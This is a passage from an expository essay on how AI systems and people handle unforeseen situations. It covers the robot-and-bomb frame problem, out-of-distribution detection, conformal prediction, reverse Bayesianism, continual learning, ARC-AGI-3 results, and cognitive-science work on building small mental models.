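For an agent that can handle 101 steps with δ = 0.1, the estimate of a transition probability of 80 per cent is off by at most 6 percentage points. In that sense, the agent must have learned a *world model*, a set of predictions about what each action leads to. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered models were accurate on average, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

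This guarantee is weakest for rare events. If a transition has a probability of one in a million, like the bomb in the office building, the error bound for the same agent is about 150 times that probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still be as capable as the theorem requires. The bound would exclude this only if the agent could handle goals with more than two million steps. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent need not learn every unlikely transition.

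Both theorems also take the range of possibilities as given. The 2025 theorem has a fixed set of states. Richens and Everitt don't assume that the agent knows what all the variables are, but their theorem covers only shifts within a fixed set of variables, not shifts that alter the set. If the set contains only the floor, the sign and the grip of the wheels, a robot could withstand every shift in those three, and have a perfect causal model of them, and still pull out the bomb along with the battery.

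If the set contained everything that might ever matter, including bombs, the theorem would apply to the bomb, but only for a robot that already acts well whenever somebody puts one on the wagon. The theorem would still not explain how a robot could learn to do that when none of its training errands involved a bomb, which is the question it was supposed to help answer.

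## Noticing the unfamiliar and learning after training

A robot that doesn't know what a bomb is might still notice that the load on the wagon is unlike anything in its training data, and stop to ask for help. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. Surprises will still happen, and the method is meant to limit the damage they do.

### Scoring how unfamiliar something is

A detector gives each new input a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the system's own confidence. An image classifier assigns a probability to each label it knows, so a detector can flag any picture whose most likely label has a low probability.

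Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measured distance from the training examples instead. Their method has five steps:

1. Run every training picture through the trained network and store the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer produces. These numbers are the picture's *features*. Scale each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to one.
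2. Compute the features of the new picture in the same way.
3. Measure the distance from the new list to each stored list, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Use the k-th smallest distance as the score. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for a collection of 50,000 training pictures.
5. Flag the picture if its score is above a threshold, which the designers set so that about 95 per cent of familiar pictures pass.

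The method is still in use, and *Catalyst* (2026) describes a version that averages the k smallest distances. Setting the threshold requires only familiar pictures, so nobody has to imagine the unfamiliar ones.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a network that sorts small pictures into ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks. On average, the detector missed 29 per cent of pictures from five unfamiliar collections, compared with 58 per cent for the confidence score. When they trained the network to give similar features to pictures of the same kind, the detector's average fell to 11 per cent. With this training, it missed only 2 per cent of pictures of house numbers, but 39 per cent of pictures from a collection of other everyday objects and animals, which look much more like the training pictures.

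Even at 11 per cent, only about one alarm in ten would be real. The robot runs 100 errands a day, and by the Good–Turing estimate about 0.6 of them involve a new kind of load. The detector would flag about 0.5 of those and 5 of the familiar ones. Somebody has to answer every alarm, and the San Francisco power cut showed what can happen when too many requests for help arrive at once.

Such a detector does not help a robot that records only weight, because the detector scores a battery and a bomb that together weigh 30 kilograms as an ordinary load.

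### When familiar examples are enough

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a learner that sees only familiar cases can learn to label those cases and flag all others. They call the task learnable if the learner's expected error approaches that of the best rule in its hypothesis class as the sample grows. This must hold for every pairing of a familiar and an unfamiliar source within an agreed range.

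If the range includes every possible pairing, the task is not learnable for any hypothesis class worth considering, because some inputs could come from either source. A reading of 30 kilograms might mean a battery alone, or a battery and a bomb. Whether the robot should flag such readings depends on how common bombs are, and a sample of ordinary errands contains no information about that.

Fang and colleagues then considered only pairings in which the two sources never produce the same input. Even then, the task can be unlearnable for a class of rules simple enough for ordinary learning. Roughly, this is because a finite sample leaves gaps between its examples, and the sample doesn't show whether a gap contains unfamiliar cases or familiar ones that haven't turned up yet.

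They also proved that a large enough network can learn detection if the number of possible inputs is finite and the two sources don't overlap. With enough data, almost every familiar input will have appeared, so the learner can flag the rest. That could work for a robot whose inputs are four yes-or-no facts, which allow only 16 cases. But the number of possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 dots, with 256 levels for each colour, is more than 7,000 digits long, so no sample will cover them all even though the number is finite.

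A more useful result is that the nearest-neighbour method becomes reliable as the sample grows if a gap separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones and some further conditions hold. This fits the experiments, where house numbers were easy to detect and other everyday objects were hard. Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is possible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs come from similar sources, and conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion for a second measure of success, how well a detector ranks inputs by familiarity.

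These theorems set a high standard, much as Wolpert's did by averaging over every possible world. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note that detection works reasonably well in practice, and show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, "non-uniform" definition of learning. In learning theory, "non-uniform" usually means the number of examples needed may vary from case to case. But designers who don't know which case they face can't tell whether they have enough examples.

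### Odd features and unsure answers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the popular detectors of unfamiliar inputs don't measure whether an input comes from a new source. Distance scores measure whether the input has unusual features, and confidence scores measure whether the network is unsure which of its known labels to choose.

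In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, so the network hadn't learned one. A distance-based detector ranked a dog as stranger than a picture from a familiar class only 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

A network's confidence can be a misleading sign of whether an input is familiar. Networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs. They were also less confident about ordinary photographs containing several objects, even though these came from the same source as their training data.

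When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures, one distance-based detector improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar pictures to choose those features, and the features that worked best for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others. This is the problem of relevance again, because a designer has to know which differences matter before knowing which unfamiliar cases will arise.

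Another remedy is to teach the system an extra label for "something else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. It correctly put bottles and cans under the extra label, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Designers could also compare several trained copies and treat disagreement as a warning, which might have worked for the BERT copies. Li and colleagues object that such disagreement comes from having too little data to settle on one model, so it should shrink as the familiar sample grows, even for inputs that remain just as unfamiliar. In their experiment with a related method, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as they added training data.

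Some tests for detecting unfamiliar inputs are harsh. In one, a language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs accepted more than 95 per cent of the pairs from another collection as familiar, and each counted as a failure. But both collections pose the same task, so if the model answered the new pairs correctly, accepting them did no harm. The robot's designers need an alarm only for unfamiliar loads where its usual rule is wrong, such as the bomb but not the wedding cake.

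Li and colleagues recognise this conflict. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar pictures lowered its accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar ones, which it should have handled.

### Conformal prediction

A system can also express its uncertainty by giving a range of answers. *Conformal prediction* is a way to choose the range so that it includes the truth as often as the designers want, under one assumption. Suppose the robot forecasts how long each errand will take, and the designers want ranges that are right 90 per cent of the time:

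1. They set aside 99 errands that the robot hasn't trained on, called the calibration set, and record how many minutes each forecast was off by.
2. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. In the general recipe, which *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) sets out, the position for n errors and a target of 1 − α is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
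3. If the 90th smallest error is 4 minutes, the robot gives its next forecast as a range of 4 minutes either way.

This works because, if the next errand is like the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range includes the true time. This holds even if the forecasts are bad, but the ranges will then be wide.

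The guarantee assumes that the calibration errands and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. *Conformal Prediction for Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (2024) explains that without exchangeability, the new error may not be equally likely to have every rank, and the guarantee can fail. If the next building has a slow lift that adds ten minutes to every trip, the robot's ranges could be wrong every time.

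In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested this with networks that look for tumours in tissue images. They trained the networks on images from three clinics. The guarantee held for new images from the same clinics but failed for images from two others. After they recalibrated with 1,000 images from the new clinics, the guarantee held again. The method can recover from a change of clinic, but somebody has to notice the change and label the new images.

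The guarantee also holds only on average. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a clinic where 95 per cent of patients are white and 5 per cent are black. If the ranges are right for 92 per cent of the white patients and 62 per cent of the black patients, they are right for just over 90 per cent overall, so the guarantee still holds. In their own tests on skin lesions, coverage was above the promised level for the most common harmless kind and below it for melanoma.

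*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) reduces the loss of coverage in a new setting by using the classifier's own provisional labels, so nobody has to label new cases. The method produces larger sets of answers, which can be a serious drawback when there are few answers to choose from. If the robot must decide whether to pull, the set "pull or don't pull" always includes the right action but doesn't help the robot decide.

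Classifiers are also limited to building these sets from the labels their designers gave them. If no label exists for a bomb, even the set of all labels leaves it out.

### Possibilities missing from the list

Decision theorists call such an omission an *unforeseen contingency*. Their standard model of a choice lists the ways things could turn out, called states, and gives each one a probability. Even a state with a probability of zero is on the list, but an unforeseen contingency isn't, so it has no probability at all. McCarthy made the same distinction when he said that people crossing a river usually don't make the list on which a sea monster would appear.

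This matters because Bayes' rule, the usual rule for learning from evidence, works only with states already on the list. An agent that learns that some states are impossible removes them and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one, but it cannot add a state this way.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for the moment of discovery. Suppose the wagon won't move, and the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the brake is on and a 0.4 probability that a wheel has jammed. A porter then mentions that people sometimes chain wagons to the wall. The robot adds this third explanation and gives it a probability of 0.1. That leaves 0.9 for the other two, and the rule requires the robot to keep their old ratio of 3 to 2:

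- The brake is on: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.
- A wheel has jammed: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.
- The wagon is chained: 0.1.

The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. If the robot looks and finds no chain, it removes that explanation and divides the probabilities of the other two by 0.9. This returns them to 0.6 and 0.4, the values they would have had if nobody had mentioned chains.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how an agent chooses. Their new assumption is that an agent's ranking of lotteries with known chances doesn't depend on which actions it is considering. Other assumptions connect its choices before and after the discovery, so that learning about chains gives the robot no reason to change its mind about bets between the brake and the wheel. Karni and Vierø distinguish discovering a new action or outcome, which expands the list, from discovering that a known action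 can lead to a known outcome. After the second kind of discovery, the agent can assign a positive probability to something it had listed but thought impossible.

The 0.1 has to come from other evidence, such as how often porters say they use chains. The rule does not determine it, since a robot could give the chain 0.01 or 0.8 and still keep the ratio of 3 to 2.

It is harder to decide how much probability to reserve before anyone has mentioned the chain. Karni and Vierø (2016) let the agent anticipate that it may discover things it can't yet imagine, and show how its choices, such as paying more to keep its options open, could reveal how likely it thinks this is. Their model describes what an agent believes about its own ignorance, but not what it ought to believe. Human judgement is a doubtful guide, because people tend to neglect possibilities that a list leaves out.

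The Good–Turing estimate for new kinds of load is 0.6 per cent. It does rest on evidence, and the robot could reserve that much probability for them. This is small enough to ignore if new loads are like wedding cakes, but not if they are like bombs.

Philosophers have both defended and criticised the requirement to keep the old ratios. It is reasonable when a discovery bears equally on the old possibilities, but many discoveries do not. Suppose the porter explains that people chain wagons so that they don't have to use the brake. The chain then replaces the brake in some of the cases where the robot expected the brake to be on, and the sensible probabilities might be 0.5 for the brake, 0.4 for the wheel and 0.1 for the chain. The ratio of brake to wheel has changed from 3:2 to 5:4.

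A defender can reply that the porter revealed a new possibility, the existence of chains, and also gave ordinary evidence about brakes by explaining why people use them. Bayes' rule can handle that evidence. This reply saves the rule for discoveries but makes it less useful, because discoveries rarely arrive without such evidence. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relaxed the theory by letting a discovery rule out something the agent had thought possible. In general, an agent has to work out what a discovery bears on before it can tell which of its old beliefs to keep.

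### Changing after training

Discoveries are of little use to a system that can't learn from them. A language model can learn something new from the text it is working from, without any change to its weights. If its instructions define a red tag as "leave this wagon" in the new building, the model can apply the convention at once. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It is fast and easy to reverse, but the lesson lasts only as long as the text remains in use. How well the model uses the text depends on what it learned in training.

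A more lasting approach is to keep adjusting the weights while the system is in use. If someone supplies the right answers, this is just more ordinary training. Otherwise, the system can train on a task whose answer it already has, such as filling in a hidden part of the new input, in the hope that this adapts its features to the new setting.

Adjusting the weights can damage what the system learned before. Suppose the robot decides by a single load limit, which it learned to set at 50 kilograms in the office. It moves to a building with weak floors, where it should not pull anything over 30 kilograms, and training there lowers the limit to 30. Back in the office, it refuses 40-kilogram loads that it used to pull. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference, though it is now better known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

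The problem of learning after training closely resembles the original frame problem. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to state what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't change. A system that learns a new fact likewise has to change some of its answers without changing the rest. In a program that stores separate sentences, the others stay the same unless somebody edits them, but in a neural network the same weights contribute to many answers, so any adjustment could affect any of them. Designers can mix old examples in with the new ones, or penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, but both methods protect only what the designers thought to rehearse or measure.

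### Learning enough without knowing it

A system that keeps learning might eventually meet every fact it needs. In *Learning a Plan in the Limit*, Caldon and Martin (2007) work out what this would and wouldn't achieve. They consider a robot that receives bags of blocks, one after another, and must sort each bag into at least two equal piles, with at least two blocks in each. It can't see how many blocks a bag contains, so it needs one procedure that works for every bag it will ever get.

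The first bag has 20 blocks. The robot deals them out one at a time into four piles until the bag is empty, which gives four piles of five. The same procedure works for a bag of 40. The third bag has 15 blocks, and dealing them into four piles leaves one pile short. The robot revises its procedure to use five piles, which works for all three bags.

If every bag in the series contains a multiple of five, the robot never has to change its procedure again. It has succeeded after three bags, but it can't know this. After two bags, four piles looked just as good, and they would have stayed right if every later bag had contained a multiple of four.

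Caldon and Martin prove that no learner can succeed on every series of this kind and also correctly signal when it has finished. Finitely many facts are enough, but nobody can know in advance which facts or how many. The designers therefore can't collect enough examples first and plan afterwards, because a reliable test for "enough" would let them build the learner that the proof rules out.

The result assumes that every relevant fact eventually turns up and that the learner may make any finite number of mistakes along the way. Even with these generous assumptions, Caldon and Martin show that for some harder planning problems, including some in which outside events interrupt the plan, no learner is guaranteed to settle on a working plan, however long it continues.

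### Exploring an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how well systems learn in unfamiliar situations. It consists of small game-like environments in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the abilities that the new test requires. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so a system that finds the solution after thousands of random moves scores low.

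The foundation's earlier tests used fixed puzzles, and it had learned from them that developers could end up training systems to suit a test. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), interactive environments measure more directly whether a system can adapt to "unknown unknowns" without earlier exposure to them.

People can solve all the environments. When the test came out, the best language models scored below 1 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50 per cent in the April revision of the foundation's paper. A few months earlier, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) had reported that a much simpler method did significantly better than the leading language models of the time. The method explored systematically, keeping a map of the states it had visited and trying the most visually promising actions first. So in 2025 the models were failing partly at the basic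 task of keeping track of what they had already tried.

The scores then rose very quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it published two scores for OpenAI's new model. They differ because of the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and manages its memory:

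| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7 |
| Provider Adapter, with memory features that OpenAI designed | 99.9 |

The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models' scores. The higher score shows that the model could figure out how nearly all these games worked when it had better help managing what it had seen. In October, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which records people thinking aloud as they play, noted that other recent harnesses also do well on the public environments. Those results are weaker evidence, because developers can study the public environments while building a harness.

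These results are strong evidence that trained systems are not always helpless beyond their training examples. A system can learn how to investigate and can apply that skill to situations outside the training sample. But every environment in the test allows investigation. The answer can be found, the designers built the games from basic notions that people share, and a wrong move only wastes some actions.

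### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Caldon and Martin illustrate learning from experience with a boatman. One day he overloads his boat slightly, sees water coming over the side, and loads it less from then on. He can learn this way because the mistake was too small to sink the boat.

The robot with the bomb gets no such warning. Pulling the wagon out would teach it what it needs to know about bombs, but the explosion would destroy it before it could use the lesson. The risk also grows with the number of new things a robot tries. If a robot keeps meeting 0.6 new kinds of load a day, it will meet about 220 in a year. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the robot at the first attempt, the robot has about a 20 per cent chance of being destroyed within the year.

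The boatman can also learn from stories about other people's accidents, and a robot can learn from the records of robots that were blown up. But the first accident still has to happen, and the record has to include what caused it. Training in a simulator can avoid that first accident only if the designers knew to include bombs in the simulation.

A cautious robot could experiment only with actions it can reverse. It might look under the cover before pulling, or move the wagon an inch and wait. But it has to know which actions are reversible, and that depends on the circumstances. Moving a wagon an inch is harmless with almost any load, but it would set off a bomb triggered by movement.

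## How people build a small model of each situation

A person sent to fetch the battery would probably look at what else was on the wagon and never think about the colour of the walls. A leading explanation in cognitive science is that people reason with small mental models, each built for the situation at hand. Each model includes a few causes and effects and leaves out everything else the person knows. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people think with internal models of the world. Researchers have recently tried to explain how large such a model should be and how people build one.

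### Which causes to leave out

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, suppose that all of a person's causal knowledge forms one very large network, with arrows running from causes to effects. Calculating with the whole network would take too long, so the person has to use only part of it. The *causal frame problem* is the question of which part to use.

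A smaller model is less accurate, but a larger one takes more work. If P is the full model and P\* is a smaller one, the best choice is the P\* that minimises

KL(P ‖ P\*) + c(P\*)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far the smaller model's probabilities for the question at hand are from the full model's, and is zero when they agree. The second term is a penalty for using the smaller model, which could be a fixed amount for each variable.

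You can leave some variables out of a model without making it less accurate. In one of Icard and Goodman's examples, Mary takes her bicycle when she goes cycling. She may wear cycling gloves because she is going cycling or because she has lost her usual pair. If you already know that she is going cycling, her gloves provide no further evidence about whether she has her bicycle, so you can ignore which gloves she is wearing and whether she has lost her usual pair.

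Now suppose you know only that Mary is wearing cycling gloves. The possibility that she has lost her usual gloves matters here, because it would also explain why she is wearing these. In one version of the example, the chance that she is going cycling and the chance that she has lost her usual gloves are each 50 per cent. The full model gives a 67 per cent probability that she has her bicycle, whereas a model that leaves out the lost gloves gives 95 per cent.

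That error would matter to someone who wanted to be 90 per cent sure before acting. But someone who only has to guess yes or no will say yes with either model, and will be right 67 per cent of the time. Icard and Goodman also consider a reasoner who imagines one case at random from the model and gives the answer that is true in that case. This reasoner is right 56 per cent of the time with the full model and 66 per cent with the smaller one, because the smaller model overstates the probability of the likelier answer and so the reasoner gives that answer more often. Over more than seven million settings of the probabilities, leaving out the lost gloves lowered this reasoner's success rate by only about 2 percentage points on average.

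The same trade-off applies to how far back to look. Suppose air pressure is either high or low, and has a 90 per cent chance of staying the same from one day to the next. Sun or cloud indicates the day's pressure correctly 80 per cent of the time. Every past day is evidence about today's pressure, but older days add little. If it is sunny today, there is an 80 per cent chance that the pressure is high. Knowing that yesterday was also sunny raises this to 92 per cent, a third sunny day raises it to 95 per cent, and an endless run of sunny days raises it to only 96 per cent. When Icard and Goodman penalized models by 0.02 bits for each day included, the best model never had more than three days, even when pressure changed less often than in this example.

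People's mistakes fit this account in one respect. They tend to ignore alternative causes when they predict an effect from a cause, but much less when they reason from an effect to its cause. Icard and Goodman calculated that ignoring an alternative loses 0.36 bits on average in prediction and 0.92 bits or more in diagnosis, so people ignore alternatives where it usually does less harm. However, this explanation assumes that people work out the probabilities fairly exactly. For a reasoner who imagines a single case instead, ignoring the alternative does more harm in prediction than in diagnosis. People also ignore alternatives in some cases where the mistake is serious. The theory may therefore explain the general habit better than it explains particular judgements.

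Icard and Goodman acknowledge that they analyse the problem from a "god's eye" point of view. Finding the best small model by their formula requires comparing it with the full model, which is the calculation the small model was supposed to avoid.

### Planning a route through a maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people simplify a problem in this way before they solve it. They scored each simplified version of a maze as follows:

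value = (how well the resulting plan works in the real maze) − (number of obstacles included)

People plan using the simplified maze, but whether the plan works depends on the real one. If they leave out an obstacle that blocks their route, they will run into it, whereas including one on the far side of the maze probably just wastes some effort.

In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view. Afterwards, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, a good planner would include in a model of the maze.

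Ho and colleagues tested whether people just notice whatever is near their path. They designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still important for choosing it, for example because they blocked a tempting alternative. The researchers asked 78 people which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just completed. The theory predicted both how accurately people remembered the obstacles and how confident they were.

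Other groups saw the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, or followed a trail of crumbs along a route that someone else had planned. What they remembered didn't fully explain what the planners remembered, so planning itself seems to have affected what people noticed. In another version, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to reveal it, and the theory predicted which ones they chose to look at.

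This is good evidence that people plan with simplified versions of a problem, but it doesn't explain how they find those versions. Ho and colleagues made their predictions with a program that tried every possible selection of obstacles and worked out a plan for each one. Seven obstacles allow 128 selections, but 40 would allow more than a trillion. Ho and colleagues do not claim that people search this way, and they leave how people find good simplifications to later research.

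*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation of how people choose what to include. Its model simulates what will happen and adds objects to its representation of the situation as it goes. The simulation guides where the model looks next, and an object is added when looking there shows that the object could matter. The model makes useful predictions even though its representation includes only a small share of the objects at any point.

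This approach might have saved Dennett's first robot, R1. If R1 had imagined the wagon rolling out of the room and looked at what moved with it, it would have seen the bomb. That would not have been enough if the bomb had been inside a closed crate, because the load would have looked ordinary.

### Writing a model for the occasion

In the mazes, everything that could matter was on the screen. More often, people have to draw on what they remember. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose an account of how they do this, and present it as a response to the frame problem. It consists of two approximations:

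P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | M)

Here A is the answer, τ is the task and K is everything the reasoner knows. The first approximation replaces K with K′, a small part of K that is relevant to the task. The second replaces K′ with M, a small model built from K′. Wong and colleagues call any system that works this way a *model synthesis architecture*.

Their own version builds each model with Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta. The models it builds are *probabilistic programs*, which make random choices as they run, so that each run produces one way that events could have gone. Suppose Kay beats Avery at tug-of-war but pulls a shoulder muscle in the process, and we want to know who will win a rematch. The system works in five steps:

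1. **Parse the problem.** The language model translates each statement and question into code. "Kay beat Avery in the first match" becomes a condition that a run must satisfy. The code can refer to a pulled muscle before anything defines what that does.
2. **Retrieve background knowledge.** The language model writes down, in ordinary English, what the problem leaves out, such as that an injured athlete pulls less hard in later matches.
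3. **Draw the dependencies.** The language model lists the variables and what each one depends on. An athlete's pull might depend on strength, effort and earlier injuries. The system produces eight versions of this list and the background description, has the language model score them, and keeps the best.
4. **Write the program.** The language model turns the description into a complete program. In one program from the study, a shoulder injury multiplies an athlete's pull by 0.7.
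5. **Infer the answer.** The computer runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the observations, and counts the answers in the rest. This step doesn't use the language model.

We can work through the last step with a simpler program. Each athlete is equally likely to be strong, with a pull of 10, or weak, with a pull of 6, and a coin toss decides a tie. In 1,000 runs, Kay wins the first match about 500 times, and we keep only those runs. Kay is strong and Avery is weak in about 250 of them, and the two are evenly matched in the rest. Without the injury, Kay would win the rematch in about 375 of the 500 runs, or 75 per cent. The injury reduces her pull to 7 if she is strong and 4.2 if she is weak, so she now wins only in the 250 or so runs where she is strong and Avery is weak, or 50 per cent.

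### The Model Olympics

Wong and colleagues compared this system with people in three experiments on made-up sports tournaments, which they called the "Model Olympics". The first two used tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, and the third left out biathlon.

| Experiment | What the description of the sport included | Tournaments | People judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A detailed account of what affects the results | 18 | 78 |
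| 2 | The main factors, without how they work | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | The same as in 2, plus a new fact from another participant | 9 | 20 |

People read the results of a few matches, then answered eight questions about things like an athlete's strength, how hard the athlete had tried in a particular match, and who would win a new one. They gave five answers to each question to show how uncertain they were. Wong and colleagues put the same questions to their system and to Llama on its own, with and without reasoning in writing first. For the first two experiments, they also wrote programs by hand.

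The system's answers matched people's about as closely as the answers of two randomly chosen halves of the participants matched each other, both in their average and in their spread. People's answers varied a lot, so this was not a very demanding standard. In the biathlon, Llama alone matched people about as well as the full system did. The system had a clearer advantage in canoe racing, which has nearly the same causal structure as tug-of-war but, unlike tug-of-war, had not appeared in published experiments that Llama could have learned from.

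The advantage was largest in the third experiment. A separate group of 20 people had acted as commentators, writing facts that would change their own predictions, such as that an athlete had just had an energy drink or that a canoeist was new to the sport. A program written in advance for tug-of-war has no variable for energy drinks, so Wong and colleagues had no hand-written programs for comparison in this experiment. Their system could write a new program that included the drink.

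Llama on its own tended to give surprising results too much weight. In one canoe-racing tournament, an athlete's teams usually lost to one opponent's teams but beat them once. People rated the athlete weaker than average, whereas Llama rated them particularly strong. A program is less likely to make this mistake because its estimate has to account for all the other results as well as the surprising win.

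The results are promising for a first test, but they show only that the system's answers resemble people's. People might reach similar answers in some other way. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and Wong and colleagues did not compare their system with the leading reasoning models of the time. They expect such models to do better on these questions, and probably also to write better programs inside a system like theirs.

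### What the language model has to supply

The system reasons well about the facts in its small model, so its success depends on having the right facts. In Kay's case, suppose the language model had written that a shoulder injury multiplies an athlete's pull by 0.5 instead of 0.7. A strong but injured Kay would then have a pull of 5, less than a weak Avery's 6, and her chance in the rematch would be zero instead of 50 per cent. If the language model had left out the injury's effect, her chance would have stayed at 75 per cent. All three versions of the program would run without errors, which is the only test the system applies to a finished program. The language model that suggests the background facts also judges whether they are relevant.

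The third experiment is also easier than it may seem. Wong and colleagues kept nine of the 81 facts that the commentators wrote. They removed any that had not changed the commentator's own prediction in the required direction, then chose facts about a single athlete, leaving out general ones such as rain. Each fact also appeared in the text given to the system, so it had to work out what an energy drink does without having to come up with the possibility of one. This resembles telling R1 that there is a bomb on the wagon and asking what will happen if it pulls the wagon.

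At first, the system could not interpret facts that affect only later matches, such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4". Wong and colleagues had to add an example that showed how to represent events in order. The system could recombine ideas from its examples but had trouble producing new ones.

A small model could still prevent some of the mistakes that language models make. In their answers to the car wash question, a short distance often outweighed the goal of washing the car. If a program included the car's location and a rule that only a car at the car wash gets washed, no run in which the owner walks would end with a clean car, however short the distance. The language model would still have to include the car's location in the program, and Wong and colleagues did not test questions of this kind.

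*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) develops the reasoning side further by combining language models with programs to explain how people form hypotheses and choose what to investigate next. Its models fit people's behaviour across a range of tasks better than models designed for each experiment, while language models alone did not reproduce that behaviour. But the paper leaves open how such systems could go beyond their training data.

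Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, propose that people's understanding of other minds works like a small programming language, built around words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". The same language can describe one person looking for lunch or several people guessing what the others believe. By design, it doesn't include other knowledge, such as the fact that nobody can walk through a wall, which has to come from elsewhere. This explains how a fixed set of concepts could apply to endlessly many social situations, but a person who knows the language still needs some other way to tell which outside facts matter in each one.

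Wong and colleagues have made good progress on the computational problem of relevance, because their system retrieves a few facts without searching all its stored information. They leave the epistemological problem of which facts to retrieve to a language model that learned from a finite sample. If that sample gave the model no basis for connecting a wagon with bombs, the program will contain no bomb, and every run will end with the battery safely outside. Wong and colleagues could fairly reply that people also learned what is relevant from finite experience, and that they aimed to explain how people think, including their mistakes.

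### When people leave causes out

People can overlook causes they know. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree for why a car won't start had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

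Other people saw the tree with three of the named branches missing. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by as much as the full tree's readers had given to the missing branches. It grew by much less:

| Missing branches | Share that "all other problems" should have received (%) | Share that people gave it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 |
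| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47 | 14 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61 | 23 |

People restored only about a sixth of what was missing from the first shortened tree, and just over a quarter of what was missing from the second. They assigned most of the missing share to the remaining branches. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

Fischhoff and his colleagues concluded that causes missing from the diagram tend not to come to mind. In 1988, Edward Hirt and John Castellan suggested instead that people interpret the remaining branches more broadly to cover the missing causes. Someone who finds no branch for the starting system might reasonably put some of its faults under the battery. This could explain part of the result, since the branches of a car's electrical system are easy to confuse. But Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same bias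 that year in hospitality managers judging problems in their own industry, and their results favoured the original explanation.

Icard and Goodman cite the fault-tree experiment as an example of people ignoring alternative causes, which they think may often be a reasonable way to save effort. The experiment is a hard case for that view because working out why a car won't start is diagnosis, where people are thought to ignore alternatives less, and because the missing branches accounted for 39 per cent of failures in one tree and 53 per cent in the other. People may have assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes, much as a reader of McCarthy's river puzzle sensibly assumes that there is no bridge. It is risky to assume the same of a safety checklist.

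People can repair a small model when it fails. Icard and Goodman mention evidence that people often add a cause when they meet an apparent contradiction. For example, a driver who blames the battery when a car won't start, then finds it fully charged, will start to think about the ignition. But people can only make such repairs if they notice the failure and survive it.

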